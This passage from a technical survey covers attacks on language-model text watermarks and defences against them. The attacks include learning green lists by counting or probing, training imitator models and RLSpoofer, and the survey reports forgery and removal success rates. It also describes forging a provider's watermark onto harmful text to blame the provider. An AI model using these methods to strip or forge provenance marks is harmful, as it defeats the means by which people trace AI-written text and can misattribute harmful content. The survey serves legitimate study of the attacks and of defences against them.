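s(T, c) = ½ min(f_w / f_b, 2) if f_w / f_b ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the ratio is about 2.8 if "house" is green, which gives a score of 1, and about 0.4 if it is red, which gives 0. The cap at 2 limits the influence of unusual counts. The attacker also sets the score to 0 when there are too few sightings, so a zero may mean either that the token looks red or that there is too little data to tell.

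### How the number of contexts grows

Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 responses of at most 800 tokens each, or up to 24 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and h = 1, there are 50,000 contexts, so the attacker sees each one 480 times on average. The average falls to one sighting per hundred contexts with h = 2, which has 2.5 billion contexts, and to about one per five million with h = 3, which has 125 trillion. Unigram uses no context, so all 24 million tokens are evidence about a single split.

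Three-token sequences are spread much less evenly in real text than these averages suggest. An attacker will see "one of the" many times and can learn which tokens the watermark favours after it. But most three-token sequences in a new text are rare, so the attacker will have little or no data on them.

A wide context gives this protection only if the rule depends on all of its tokens together. The main target of the study was SelfHash, a variant of the green-red scheme that earlier work had recommended and considered safe from forgery. Its rule looks at the three preceding tokens, T₁ to T₃, and at the candidate token T itself. It hashes each of the four to a number, H, and computes the seed for the split as

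min{H(T₁), H(T₂), H(T₃), H(T)} × key × H(T).

So for a given candidate, only the token with the smallest hash matters. If "old" has a very small hash, "house" almost always has the same colour when "old" is one of the three tokens before it, whatever the other two are. The attacker can pool all these occurrences instead of splitting them among billions of separate contexts.

To find the token that matters, the attacker compares scores. If "old" has a smaller hash than "stone", the scores for contexts that contain both should look more like the scores for "old" than like those for "stone". Sometimes the candidate itself has the smallest hash, which should happen about a quarter of the time if the hashes are effectively random. The context then drops out, and the candidate's overall frequency shows its colour. Jovanović and colleagues combine the three kinds of evidence into one score:

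s* = [s(T, all three) + 0.5 s(T, the token that matters) + 0.25 s(T, no context)] / 1.75.

The partial contexts account for much of the attack's success. Without them, the share of good forgeries that passed a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a million fell from around 80% to below 50%.

### How the scores serve forgery and removal

To forge a watermark, the attacker generates text with their own model and raises each token's logit in proportion to its score, as the provider does with the true green list. To remove a watermark, the attacker runs a paraphrasing model on the text and lowers the logits instead. The attacker can use the same counts for both, without further queries, until the provider changes the key.

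A forgery can succeed even if the scores are wrong quite often. With γ = 0.25, a text of 450 tokens has about 112 green ones by chance. A detector that flags one in a thousand unmarked texts requires about 141, so the forger needs only 28 or 29 more green tokens than chance provides, or about one in every sixteen tokens of the text.

The stolen scores can also help an attacker remove a watermark. In one published example, a watermarked story about children playing capture the flag had a z-score of 29.9. An ordinary paraphrase lowered it to 6.9, which the detector still flagged with great confidence. A paraphrase guided by the stolen scores lowered it to 0.8, well within the range of unmarked text.

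### What the attack cost and how often it worked

The attacker in the study knows that the provider uses a watermark, and knows its scheme and configuration, but not the key. Cryptographers routinely assume that an attacker knows everything except the key. The attacker sees only finished responses, not token probabilities, and cannot use the detector.

The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and about 10,000 were enough to reach nearly the same success rate. The provider's models were Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and the attacker usually generated text with Mistral-7B. The queries asked for continuations of news articles, while the tests used creative writing, book reports, fake news and harmful requests, so the attack could not rely on having seen similar prompts.

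A forgery counted as a success if the detector flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 gave it at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy. The detector was set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a thousand. Forged texts averaged about 450 tokens. A removal counted as a success if the detector missed the paraphrase and the paraphrase kept the original meaning, as judged by an automatic similarity measure. These texts had more than 1,000 tokens before paraphrasing. For each attack, the table gives the ranges over two models and two sets of prompts. In the last scheme, Sum, the rule adds up the hashes of the three preceding tokens, so it depends on all three.

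| Scheme | What fixes the split, besides the key | Forgery | Removal, paraphrasing alone | Removal with stolen scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| Green-red, h = 1 | The preceding token | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | The candidate and the smallest hash of four | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum | Three preceding tokens together | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

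Sum was the hardest to forge, as expected from the growth in contexts. Attacks using three other models succeeded even less often, between 22% and 58% of the time. An attacker with a few tens of dollars could still forge it often enough to matter, because each failed attempt costs almost nothing.

Researchers had expected this trade-off between resisting theft and surviving a paraphrase, and the table confirms it for attackers without stolen scores. Jovanović and colleagues argue that the trade-off no longer holds once stealing is possible, because an attacker who steals the rule can also use it to remove the watermark. Stolen scores let attackers remove Unigram's watermark in most cases, though it had been nearly immune to removal without them. A provider that chooses a narrow context for robustness is therefore protected only from attackers who haven't learned the rule by counting words.

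An attacker could damage a provider by forging its watermark on harmful text. In one test, the attacker learned SelfHash's rule only from harmless answers by Llama-2-13B, which refused every harmful request in the test set. The attacker then used Mistral-7B, which refused 4% of the requests, to write the harmful texts. Of these texts, 87% were of acceptable quality and carried SelfHash's watermark. In a separate test, the attacker paraphrased existing unmarked texts and put the watermark on at least 74% of them.

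Access to a yes-or-no detector raised the success rate further. An attacker who wrote five versions of each text and kept the best one that passed succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases. Milis and colleagues found that such a detector barely helps forgers, but their forgers had no stolen scores to start from.

The quality test was fairly lenient. GPT-4 gave 9 out of 10 to one published forgery, a letter asking the city of Berkeley to refund a boring basketball camp, although a stray half-sentence about budgets follows the signature. An unfinished guide to making electronic music passed with a 7. Some successful forgeries would therefore look odd to a careful reader, though perhaps no odder than much of what the small models of the time wrote without any attack.

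The watermark's high strength (δ = 4) also helped the attacker. An attacker would learn less from each observation of a weaker watermark, though the provider would also find it harder to detect. However, forgery still succeeded about 80% of the time when the watermark switched among three keys, far above the 13% that Pang and colleagues measured with a different attack and setup.

Jovanović and colleagues tested removal on long texts because earlier work had shown that plain paraphrasing is effective below about 400 tokens, as it was in the tests by Milis and colleagues. Stolen scores therefore help removal most when a text is long enough to give the detector plenty of evidence.

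### Asking the model to choose between two words

To learn the rule by counting, an attacker has to know how the scheme uses its context and wait for useful contexts to turn up. *De-mark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by prompting the model directly. The attacker gives the model a short context and two candidate words, and tells it to start its answer with the context followed by either word, chosen at random.

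An unmarked model should choose each word about half the time. If one word is green and the other is red, a watermark with δ = 2 raises the green word's share to 88%. If both have the same colour, the split stays near even. No model is perfectly fair, so suppose that it would choose the green word with probability 0.5 + ε without the watermark. The logarithm of the odds with the watermark is then

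δ + ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)].

If the model's own preferences lean towards green as often as towards red, the second term averages to zero, leaving δ. Chen and colleagues also ask each question with the words in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

The attacker can sort words into green and red by comparing many of them in pairs, and can then find h by shortening the context one token at a time. The colours stay the same until the context loses a token that the rule uses, and then they scramble. The method found the correct h in tests with h = 1, 3, 5 and 7. It also estimates δ, though less precisely when δ is small.

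In the main tests, with h = 3, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the method identified the colours of about 87% of words when the model's interface reported token probabilities. When it didn't, Chen and colleagues estimated the probabilities from ten samples per question, and accuracy was about 86%. A detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand flagged between 79% and 99% of the 300-token forgeries as watermarked. An older OpenAI model rated the forgeries' quality about the same as that of unmarked text.

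Probing lets an attacker learn the rule for any context they choose, however rare in ordinary writing, but learning one context doesn't help with the next. Sorting 50 words takes 1,225 comparisons, or 2,450 if each pair is tested in both orders, and with h = 3 nearly every new token in a text brings a new context. Chen and colleagues list the number of queries as a limitation. The counting attack collects its text once and can then work without contacting the provider.

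Their removal method also needs an interface that reports the probabilities of the provider's model for its most likely next tokens. It undoes the estimated boost to the green tokens before drawing one, so the output is close to what the unmarked model would have written, without any paraphrasing. Across three small models, the method lowered the share of texts detected from 82–99% to 2–26%.

Chen and colleagues also tested removal on GPT-3.5, where the detection rate fell from about 90% to 25%. OpenAI had not watermarked that model, so the researchers added the watermark themselves, using the probabilities that OpenAI's interface reported. The test therefore shows that the method works on a commercial model, but not that it removes a commercial watermark.

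### Counting without knowing the rule

The counting attack can also work when the attacker doesn't know how the scheme uses its context. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that each preceding token either matters or doesn't, so three preceding tokens give eight possible patterns, from none of them mattering to all three. Their attacker builds a table of scores for each pattern and picks one at every step of writing. The attacker favours tables that promote words that are both likely at that point and common after the same context in the watermarked samples.

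They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen forgery higher than a randomly chosen unmarked text. An AUC of 0.5 means forgeries look no more watermarked than ordinary text, and an AUC of 1 means every forgery scores higher than every unmarked text. When the attacker didn't know the rule, the average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for simply averaging the eight tables. With 2,000 samples, the method did as well as the attack by Jovanović and colleagues did with 10,000.

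The AUC was between 0.86 and 0.91 for context widths of one to three and dropped to 0.61 for a width of four. This drop is weak evidence that wide contexts stop stealing, because the rules in this comparison seem to have used only the most distant token in the context. At a width of four, that token was apparently outside the three-token window that the attacker examined. At widths of one, two and three, a single table built on the right position alone reached an AUC of 0.99. An attacker who looked one token further back might well have succeeded at a width of four, but would have needed sixteen tables instead of eight.

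The absolute success rates were much lower than in the 2024 study. With 10,000 samples, between 36% and 48% of the green-red forgeries passed a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a hundred, a looser test. The older counting attack succeeded only 6% to 19% of the time under the same conditions. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because these forgeries were only 200 tokens long, which makes passing harder, and the attacker no longer knew the rule. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack does relatively large damage to text quality.

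### Does preserving the distribution prevent stealing?

Jovanović and colleagues suggested that distribution-preserving schemes might resist counting, which relies on changes in how often words appear. *PURA* (2026), which proposes a distribution-preserving scheme, argues that neither the counting attack nor De-mark applies to such schemes, because both attacks need a bias towards particular tokens that persists across samples.

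A distribution-preserving watermark can have that kind of bias, because its guarantee holds only on average over random keys. Suppose two words are equally likely, and in a given context, each key raises one to 70% and lowers the other to 30%. Half of all keys favor each word, so each word's average probability stays at 50%. But a provider that keeps one key produces the same 70–30 split every time the context recurs, and an attacker can detect it by counting words.

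The experiments support this for removal. Chen and colleagues tried De-mark on γ-reweight and DiPmark, two distribution-preserving schemes that reweight the model's probabilities. With the detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand, the detection rate fell from 34–44% to 5–25% for γ-reweight, and from 22–27% to 3% or less for DiPmark. Both watermarks were already weak, since the detector missed more than half of the watermarked texts before the attack. Chen and colleagues did not report forgeries of either watermark.

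Zhang and colleagues tried to forge two watermarks, γ-reweight and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 18% to 20% of the forgeries for γ-reweight and 4% to 13% for SynthID-Text. Both schemes therefore leak some information about their rules, since these rates are above chance, but the rates are far too low for reliable forgery, at least with 10,000 samples. SynthID-Text's four-token context may partly explain why it was harder to forge.

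Ordinary paraphrasing already evaded detection in most cases, so the stolen scores added less than their removal results suggest. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged only 3% to 27% of the plain paraphrases, and using the stolen scores to guide the paraphrasing lowered this to 4% or less. The guided paraphrases had an AUC of 0.55 or lower for all three watermarks, where 0.5 is chance. On the green-red scheme the AUC fell as low as 0.37, which means that the paraphrased texts looked less watermarked than ordinary writing. A provider could in principle look for such unusually low scores.

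### Success rates when the text has to be good

These studies used different models, detectors and standards of quality, so their success rates are hard to compare. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several stealing attacks on the green-red scheme under one protocol, including the counting attack, De-mark and an attack that treats finding the green list as an integer-programming problem. A language model trained to grade text judged the quality of the results.

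The green-red detector accepted 98% to 100% of De-mark's forgeries, but only 47% to 64% both passed the detector and met the quality standard. Pushing a text towards green words can make the watermark easy to detect but the writing worse, so a forger who wants to fool readers as well as the detector has to discard many attempts. This is a modest obstacle if generating attempts takes little effort.

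When text quality was taken into account, removal attacks that relied on stealing often did worse than asking a language model to rewrite the whole text. Rewriting also requires no samples and no knowledge of the scheme. Stealing is therefore mainly useful for forgery, and someone who only wants to remove a watermark will seldom need it, except perhaps for long texts.

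## Forging a watermark by training a model to imitate it

The counting attack and De-mark both give the attacker an explicit estimate of the rule, such as a list of words that are probably green after "old". An attacker can skip that step by training a language model on the provider's watermarked text. Training fits a model's predictions to its examples, so if the watermark makes "house" more common after "old", the trained model will also write "old house" more often, and its ordinary output will carry the watermark.

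An attacker who trains a model to imitate a watermark doesn't need to know which scheme the provider uses or how wide its context is. But training produces no table to inspect, so the attacker can't easily tell which contexts the model has learned well and which rarely appeared in its training data.

### How well a model picks up the watermark

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that a model can learn to forge a watermark by training on watermarked text. They trained Llama-2-7B on 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each, about 164 million tokens, or seven times as much text as the counting attack used. The trained model then continued news articles with ordinary sampling, and the secret detector scored 200 tokens of each continuation. The table gives the median p-values for the provider's text and the imitator's. The last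 column gives the AUC for distinguishing the imitator's text from human text.

| Scheme | Provider's text | Imitator's text | Imitator's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (h = 0) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.00 |
| Green-red, h = 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 |
| Green-red, h = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Gumbel-max, h = 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.98 |
| Gumbel-max, h = 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 | 0.88 |
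| Gumbel-max, h = 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 | 0.65 |

The provider's watermark is about equally strong at every context width, but the imitator, like the counting attack, has fewer examples of each context to learn from as the context widens. The green-red imitation was detected with near certainty until one more token of context raised its median p-value to 0.1, which is above any reasonable detection threshold.

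The result for Gumbel-max with h = 2 probably looks stronger than it is. About a third of the three-token sequences in both the provider's and the imitator's text were repeats, compared with 3% in the unwatermarked model's text. Repeated text exaggerates the evidence for a watermark when a detector counts every repeat.

A wide context makes a watermark harder to imitate, but not impossible. Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training text from 5 million to 164 million tokens and found that the imitation kept getting stronger, with no sign of levelling off. They also tested a variant in which the student model is trained on the provider's watermarked probabilities, not just its finished text. Five times as much training with that variant lowered the median p-value for green-red with h = 2 from 0.1 to 0.012.

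The imitator doesn't have to resemble the provider's model. Pythia 1.4B, a much smaller model that splits text into tokens differently, learned the green-red scheme with h = 1 almost as well (median p-value 4 × 10⁻⁶).

Gu and colleagues also wanted to use this kind of training to watermark open models. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the watermarking software, but they can't remove a watermark in the weights this way. Their watermark survived every sampling setting they tried, including temperature zero, and it survived random edits to 20% or 30% of the tokens. But further training on ordinary text removed it, which is a serious weakness for models that people download to retrain.

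### Blaming a safe model for harmful text

To test forgery, Gu and colleagues collected 52,000 answers from Llama-2-Chat-7B with a green-red watermark (h = 1). They discarded the refusals and trained Alpaca-7B, a less cautious model, on the rest. On 200 harmful questions, Llama-2-Chat never gave a harmful answer, while the trained Alpaca did 71% of the time. Those harmful answers had a median watermark-detection p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens.

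That would be suggestive evidence against the provider, but a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand, as in the tests of the counting attack, would miss most of the answers. For stretches of 200 tokens, the median p-value was 0.04, well above that detector's threshold of 0.001. The experiment showed that imitation can forge a watermark, but the counting attack, which came a few months later, was much more effective.

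Gu and colleagues also trained an imitator on text that the provider had marked half with one key and half with another. The imitator learned both watermarks only weakly, and the median p-value for the green-red watermark rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to between 0.01 and 0.03. This agrees with what Pang and colleagues found about using several keys. Gu and colleagues mainly advise using a watermark only to judge whether some model probably wrote a text, not to blame a particular model for it.

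### A faint trace is enough to prove copying but not to forge

Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if models trained on marked text inherit it. An inherited watermark can give a provider evidence that a rival trained on its output without permission. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes models trained on 200,000 watermarked question-answer pairs. In one test with SynthID-Text, the median p-value over 20,000 tokens of a trained model's output was about 9 × 10⁻²⁰.

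This is very strong evidence that the model learned from the provider, but it doesn't show that the model can forge the watermark. The p-value corresponds to a z-score of about 9. A z-score grows with the square root of the text's length, so if the signal is evenly spread, a 200-token text from the same model would have a z-score of about 0.9 and a p-value of about 0.18. A forger needs the watermark to be detectable in a single essay, while someone investigating a suspected copy can gather as much text as they like.

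*DITTO* (2025) describes a way to close this gap. The attacker first trains an imitator, then works out which word preferences the imitator acquired from the watermarked text and strengthens them as it writes. The paper claims that an attacker can greatly increase the strength of the forged watermark without a noticeable loss of quality. Later tests, described below, contradict this.

### Why a fixed key leaves something to learn

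Gumbel-max preserves the distribution of each token, yet a model learned it easily at h = 2. As with counting, the weakness is that the provider keeps using one key, and under Gumbel-max the resulting bias can be large. Suppose a word has an ordinary probability of 20% in some context, and the key gives it the number r there. Averaged over the other words' numbers, Gumbel-max sampling picks the word with probability r⁴, which is 81% if r = 0.95 and 6% if r = 0.5. A model trained on the text learns these skewed frequencies.

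*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) distinguishes three guarantees a scheme might offer: preserving the distribution of a single token, of one whole output, or of many outputs together. The third guarantee can fail when the scheme reuses random numbers, which the paper calls a key collision. The paper also proves that collisions are inevitable under existing ways of choosing those numbers. SynthID-Text skips repeated contexts, which prevents collisions within one response but not across the thousands of responses an imitator learns from.

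Exp, which takes its random numbers from a fixed list, has the same weakness. Even with 256 possible starting points, Gu and colleagues' imitator had an AUC of 0.97. They suggest that the imitator benefited from training on complete passages, each of which follows the list from a single starting point.

An undetectable watermark could not contain such patterns, because a model that had learned one could be used to test for the watermark efficiently. Undetectability would not, however, stop anyone from editing a genuinely watermarked text.

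### RLSpoofer and its hundred examples

*RLSpoofer* addresses a narrower task than writing new text. The attacker tries to reword an unmarked text so that it keeps its meaning and passes as the provider's. The attacker trains on 100 pairs, each with a 500-token unmarked text and the watermarked model's rewrite of it. The rewrites total about 50,000 watermarked tokens, 1/3,000 of the number Gu and colleagues used.

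The attacker has no key or detector, so they can't check whether any given rewrite would pass. The method therefore works on probabilities. Let P_θ be the distribution of rewrites from the attacker's model, P_h the distribution of ordinary rewrites and P_wm the distribution of watermarked ones. The aim is to move P_θ away from P_h and towards P_wm by maximising

D_KL(P_θ ‖ P_h) − D_KL(P_θ ‖ P_wm),

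where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Each divergence is the average, over the attacker's own rewrites, of the logarithm of P_θ divided by the other distribution. When one is subtracted from the other, P_θ cancels and leaves the average of

log(P_wm / P_h).

A rewrite therefore scores well if the watermarked model is more likely than an ordinary one to produce it. A word that is three times as likely under the watermark adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score, and a word a third as likely subtracts the same amount.

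The attacker knows neither distribution and estimates both by having a small language model reword text. Because such a model tends to reuse some of the wording it is given, its predictions serve as an estimate of P_h when it is given the original text and of P_wm when it is given the watermarked rewrite.

The attacker's model then learns by reinforcement. It produces rewrites, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce rewrites like those that scored well. A word counts for less in the score where the ordinary model gives one word a very high probability. If the likeliest word has a probability of 99%, the weight is 0.01, and if it has 40%, the weight is 0.6. This weighting favours changes to adjectives, verbs and adverbs over changes to numbers, which would usually alter the meaning. Without it, the success rate against one scheme fell from 56.5% to 35.5%.

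Two other parts of the training keep the rewrites usable. One rewards similarity in meaning to both texts in the pair, and the other keeps the model close to the watermarked rewrites it has seen. Training a model only to imitate the same 100 pairs almost never succeeded.

### How often RLSpoofer's forgeries passed

The provider's model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the attackers' models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A forgery counted as a success if the detector flagged it and its automatically measured similarity to the original was above 0.7. The table gives success rates on 400 texts for the 4-billion-parameter model. SWEET and EWD are green-red schemes that account for entropy. PF and PMark are distribution-preserving, and PMark works on the meaning of sentences rather than on single tokens.

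| Scheme | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs | Plain imitation, 10,000 pairs | DITTO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-red, h = 1 | 58.0% | 57.0% | 36.5% |
| Unigram | 54.8% | 28.0% | 2.3% |
| SWEET | 52.3% | 37.3% | 43.3% |
| EWD | 56.5% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| PF | 62.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| PMark | 36.3% | 21.5% | 16.5% |

On the standard green-red scheme, RLSpoofer does no better than plain imitation, but it needs only a hundredth of the examples. With a different attacking model, plain imitation was slightly ahead, at 60.3% to 57.3%. This should worry providers that hope to stop imitation by limiting each user's queries, because a service that cut customers off before their hundredth request would not be useful.

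The similarity requirement greatly narrowed the gap between the methods on EWD. DITTO's forgeries passed the detector 94.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for RLSpoofer and 62.5% for plain imitation. When the text also had to keep its meaning, DITTO and RLSpoofer each succeeded about 56% of the time and plain imitation 51.3%. A language model grading the rewrites out of 10 gave plain imitation 7.7 and the other two 6.7. DITTO did much worse with the smallest attacking model, where 97.3% of its texts passed EWD's detector but only 7.5% also kept their meaning.

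### Reasons to doubt the result on PF

RLSpoofer's 62% on PF is the most striking result in the table, since plain imitation barely worked with a hundred times as many examples. The paper attributes RLSpoofer's success to the shift that a fixed key produces even in a distribution-preserving scheme. But the published settings give PF a window of eight tokens, and very few eight-token sequences from 50,000 tokens of training text will recur in a new text. Gu and colleagues' imitator could hardly learn Gumbel-max with four tokens of context, even from 164 million tokens of training text.

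Other results suggest that the model didn't learn PF's rule. A model trained on SWEET, and never on PF, passed PF's detector with the meaning intact 47% of the time. A model trained on PF passed EWD's detector 52.5% of the time but SWEET's only 0.25%, although the published settings give EWD and SWEET the same key and context width. Success on PF also fell from about 61% with 100 pairs to 25% with 200, even though more examples should help a model learn a rule. Perhaps the rewrites have some general feature, such as repetition, that raises certain detectors' scores whatever the key. This would still be a problem for a provider that relied on those detectors, but a better detector might fix it.

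PMark's detector may simply be easy to pass. A baseline method passed it between 6% and 25% of the time, compared with about 1% for the standard green-red detector, so RLSpoofer's 36.3% pass rate is less impressive than it seems.

The claim that the attack needs no detector also deserves some caution. The researchers tuned the relative weights of the parts of the score for each scheme and model, partly by comparing how often the detector flagged the results. They report that performance varied substantially with these weights. An attacker who couldn't run the detector would have to guess them.

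The results on the green-red schemes are more convincing because plain imitation also works there and the detectors use a strict threshold of z = 4. With a few dozen pages of text watermarked by those schemes, an attacker can apparently forge a passable rewrite about half the time.

### Comparing attacks under common conditions

In MarkSec, the comparison from the end of the last section, Li and colleagues set every detector to flag about one in a hundred unmarked texts. An automatic judge graded text quality from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. Most of their 26,000 outputs test watermark removal, and several methods that seem to lead no longer do once quality is taken into account.

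SIRA, an attack that rewrites only the most suspicious-looking passages, had the highest average removal rate. Asking a language model to reword the whole text most often removed the watermark while keeping the quality acceptable. With SynthID-Text on a Llama model, SIRA removed 87% of the watermarks, but only 43% of its outputs both escaped detection and read well enough. Rewording the whole text removed 89%, and 85% of its outputs met both conditions.

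The ranking of attacks depended less on the watermark. Full rewriting had the highest average success with quality for all six schemes on the main set of prompts, although an older paraphrasing program came close on the green-red scheme and one distribution-preserving scheme. There were exceptions on individual models. With SynthID-Text on a Qwen model, for example, SIRA beat full rewriting by 87% to 85%.

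Access to the provider's token probabilities helped less than one might expect. An attack that used them to choose its edits removed 186 of 191 SynthID-Text watermarks, but only 49 of those texts passed the quality check. Full rewriting, which needs only the text, removed 178 of 192, and 170 passed.

In the removal tests, imitating a watermark worked better than reconstructing its rule. The B4 attack trains a stand-in for the watermarked model and uses it to steer a rewrite, without recovering any green list. On four versions of the green-red scheme, between 60% and 83% of its outputs escaped detection with acceptable quality, compared with 41% to 55% for the best attack that reconstructs the rule. B4 clearly beat the best general paraphraser on one version. On the other three, the two were within three percentage points of each other, which is too small a difference to rank them with 100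 texts per version.

The forgery tests covered only De-mark and the counting attack. The detector accepted nearly all of De-mark's forgeries but only 56% to 80% of the provider's genuine text, so the forgeries apparently carried a stronger watermark. They were slow to make, at about seven minutes each. The detector accepted at most 1% of the forgeries from the counting attack, which had succeeded about 80% of the time in its original tests.

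This failure doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because Li and colleagues used a different model and a weaker watermark (δ = 2 instead of 4). The forgeries scored only about 2 out of 5 for quality, which suggests that the attack failed entirely in the new setting. But the failure does show that a success rate from one set-up is a poor predictor of the rate in another. Li and colleagues did not test a trained imitator for forgery, so the evidence for RLSpoofer's rates still comes only from its own experiments. Those rates might fall under a stricter test than a similarity score of 0.7, as De-mark's did under the quality check.

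## Defences that keep the key secret

A provider can respond to forgery without changing who can check its watermark. It can make the watermarking rule harder to learn, look for signs that a forger learned the rule imperfectly, or add a second watermark that breaks when someone edits the text. Outsiders still have to trust the provider's answer, but most of these defences build on the green-red scheme or tournament sampling, so they are fairly easy to adopt.

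### Wider contexts and SEEK

The counting attack and trained imitators both need many examples of the same context, so the simplest defence is a wider context. Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* by giving the counting attack 30,000 watermarked responses. When SelfHash used its usual window of four tokens (three preceding tokens and the candidate), a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand flagged 85% to 95% of the forgeries as watermarked. With a window of six, it flagged only 10% to 31%.

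However, larger windows make the watermark less robust to paraphrasing. After ChatGPT had paraphrased watermarked news articles, a detector with a 1% false positive rate still identified 73.5% of them with a window of four, 52.9% with a window of six and 32.4% with a window of 32.

Shen and colleagues designed a scheme called SEEK to keep the wide window without this loss. SelfHash's colours change when a paraphrase replaces the token with the smallest hash, and hashes normally take so many values that only one token has it. If the hash can take only d values and d is small, several tokens often tie, and the colours stay the same as long as one of the tied tokens survives. In a window of h tokens, the expected number of tied tokens is

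(h/d) × Σ (k/d)^(h−1), summed over k from 1 to d.

With d = 16, this comes to about 1.6 tokens for a window of 16 and 2.3 for a window of 32. For a window of 16, detection after paraphrasing by ChatGPT rose from 43.1% to 72.9%.

But 16 hash values allow only 16 ways of splitting the vocabulary, so the model keeps favouring the same words and its writing becomes less varied. SEEK therefore divides the vocabulary into d parts and gives each part two possible splits. For example, the software uses one split for part 5 if any token in the window has hash value 5, and a default split otherwise. The parts vary separately, so the whole vocabulary can have up to 2^d splits, or 64 at the standard setting of d = 6.

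The table compares SEEK with SelfHash on several sets of prompts. The detector flagged one in a thousand unmarked texts for the counting attack and one in a hundred for the other columns.

| Scheme | Forgery by counting | Forgery by a trained imitator | Detected after ChatGPT's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfHash, window of four | 85–95% | 24–66% | 59–74% |
| SelfHash, window of six | 10–31% | 14–24% | 50–60% |
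| SEEK, window of six | 7–18% | 9–16% | 69–86% |

Shen and colleagues report improvements of 82% to 92% in resistance to forgery, but only relative to SelfHash with a window of four. Most of the improvement comes from SEEK's wider window, which SelfHash could also use. SEEK's main contribution is to widen the window without making the watermark easier to remove. Paraphrasing can still remove it. When the paraphrasing program DIPPER rewrote the news articles at the harsher of two settings, SEEK's detector recognised only 37% of them.

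The evidence for SEEK's resistance to forgery is experimental, and the main tests used attacks that other researchers had designed for other schemes. The design seems open to a more direct attack. Each token belongs to one part of the vocabulary, and that part has only two splits, so a token's colour depends on a single yes-or-no property of the window. An attacker who knows the hash function can sort the collected text by that property and count each token separately in the two groups. This should take only a few times as much text as stealing Unigram, however wide the window is.

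Hiding the hash function might not help much either. With six hash values and a window of six, a part uses its non-default split about 67% of the time, so an attacker who counts words without regard to context should still find many of the favoured ones. Shen and colleagues also offer a version with a window of 16, which they did not test against forgery because they expected attackers to struggle to collect enough samples. If each token has only two possible colours in that version too, they were too optimistic.

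### Replacing the key regularly

A provider can also replace its key before an attacker has seen enough text to learn the rule. It is hard to judge how much text is enough. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* that the provider can only base its estimate on the best attack it knows. In their tests on SelfHash, an attacker with 100 responses succeeded at most 9% of the time, while one with 10,000 succeeded 63% to 79% of the time. A provider relying on these figures might change its key every few hundred responses, but RLSpoofer later worked with 100 examples. A busy chatbot would reach any of these response counts very quickly.

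The provider also has to keep checking old keys, or it could no longer recognise its older texts. Each extra key gives an unmarked text another chance to match by accident, so the detector needs a higher threshold. If a provider changes its key every week for five years and wants to flag at most one unmarked text in a thousand, each of its 260 keys can have a false positive rate of only about one in 260,000. This raises the threshold from z = 3.1 to about 4.5. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the detector would require 78 green tokens instead of 69.

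That loss is tolerable. A more serious weakness of rotation is that an attacker who learns a key can keep using it after the provider retires it, because the detector still accepts it. The provider could accept old keys only for texts written while they were in use, but a copied text rarely comes with a reliable date. Rotation therefore limits how much text an attacker can use to learn each key, but it doesn't stop the attacker from using a key already learned. Aremu and colleagues discuss rotation but neither prove nor test how well it works.

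### Detecting a forger's incomplete knowledge

A forger who has learned part of the rule can choose green tokens only in the contexts they know. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, use this to distinguish forged texts from genuine ones that score equally well on the ordinary detector. Green tokens in a forged text should be concentrated in common word sequences, which the forger is likely to have seen during training. Genuine text should not show this pattern, because the provider's software can compute the colours in every context.

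The test gives each token two numbers. The first, x, is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The second, y, measures how common the token and its context are in ordinary writing. The provider doesn't know what the forger trained on, so it estimates y from a large collection of web text. The test statistic is the correlation between the two:

S = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²],

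where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the text. In practice the test uses ranks instead of the raw numbers, to limit the influence of extreme values, and ignores repeated contexts.

Genuine text turns out to have a slightly negative correlation. Very common phrases such as "United States of America" leave the model little choice, so the watermark is weak there. The size of this effect varies from text to text. To estimate it, the provider gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text and has it write a new watermarked continuation. It then compares the correlation S of the suspicious text with the correlation S′ of the new one:

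Z = (S − S′) / √(1/n + 1/n′),

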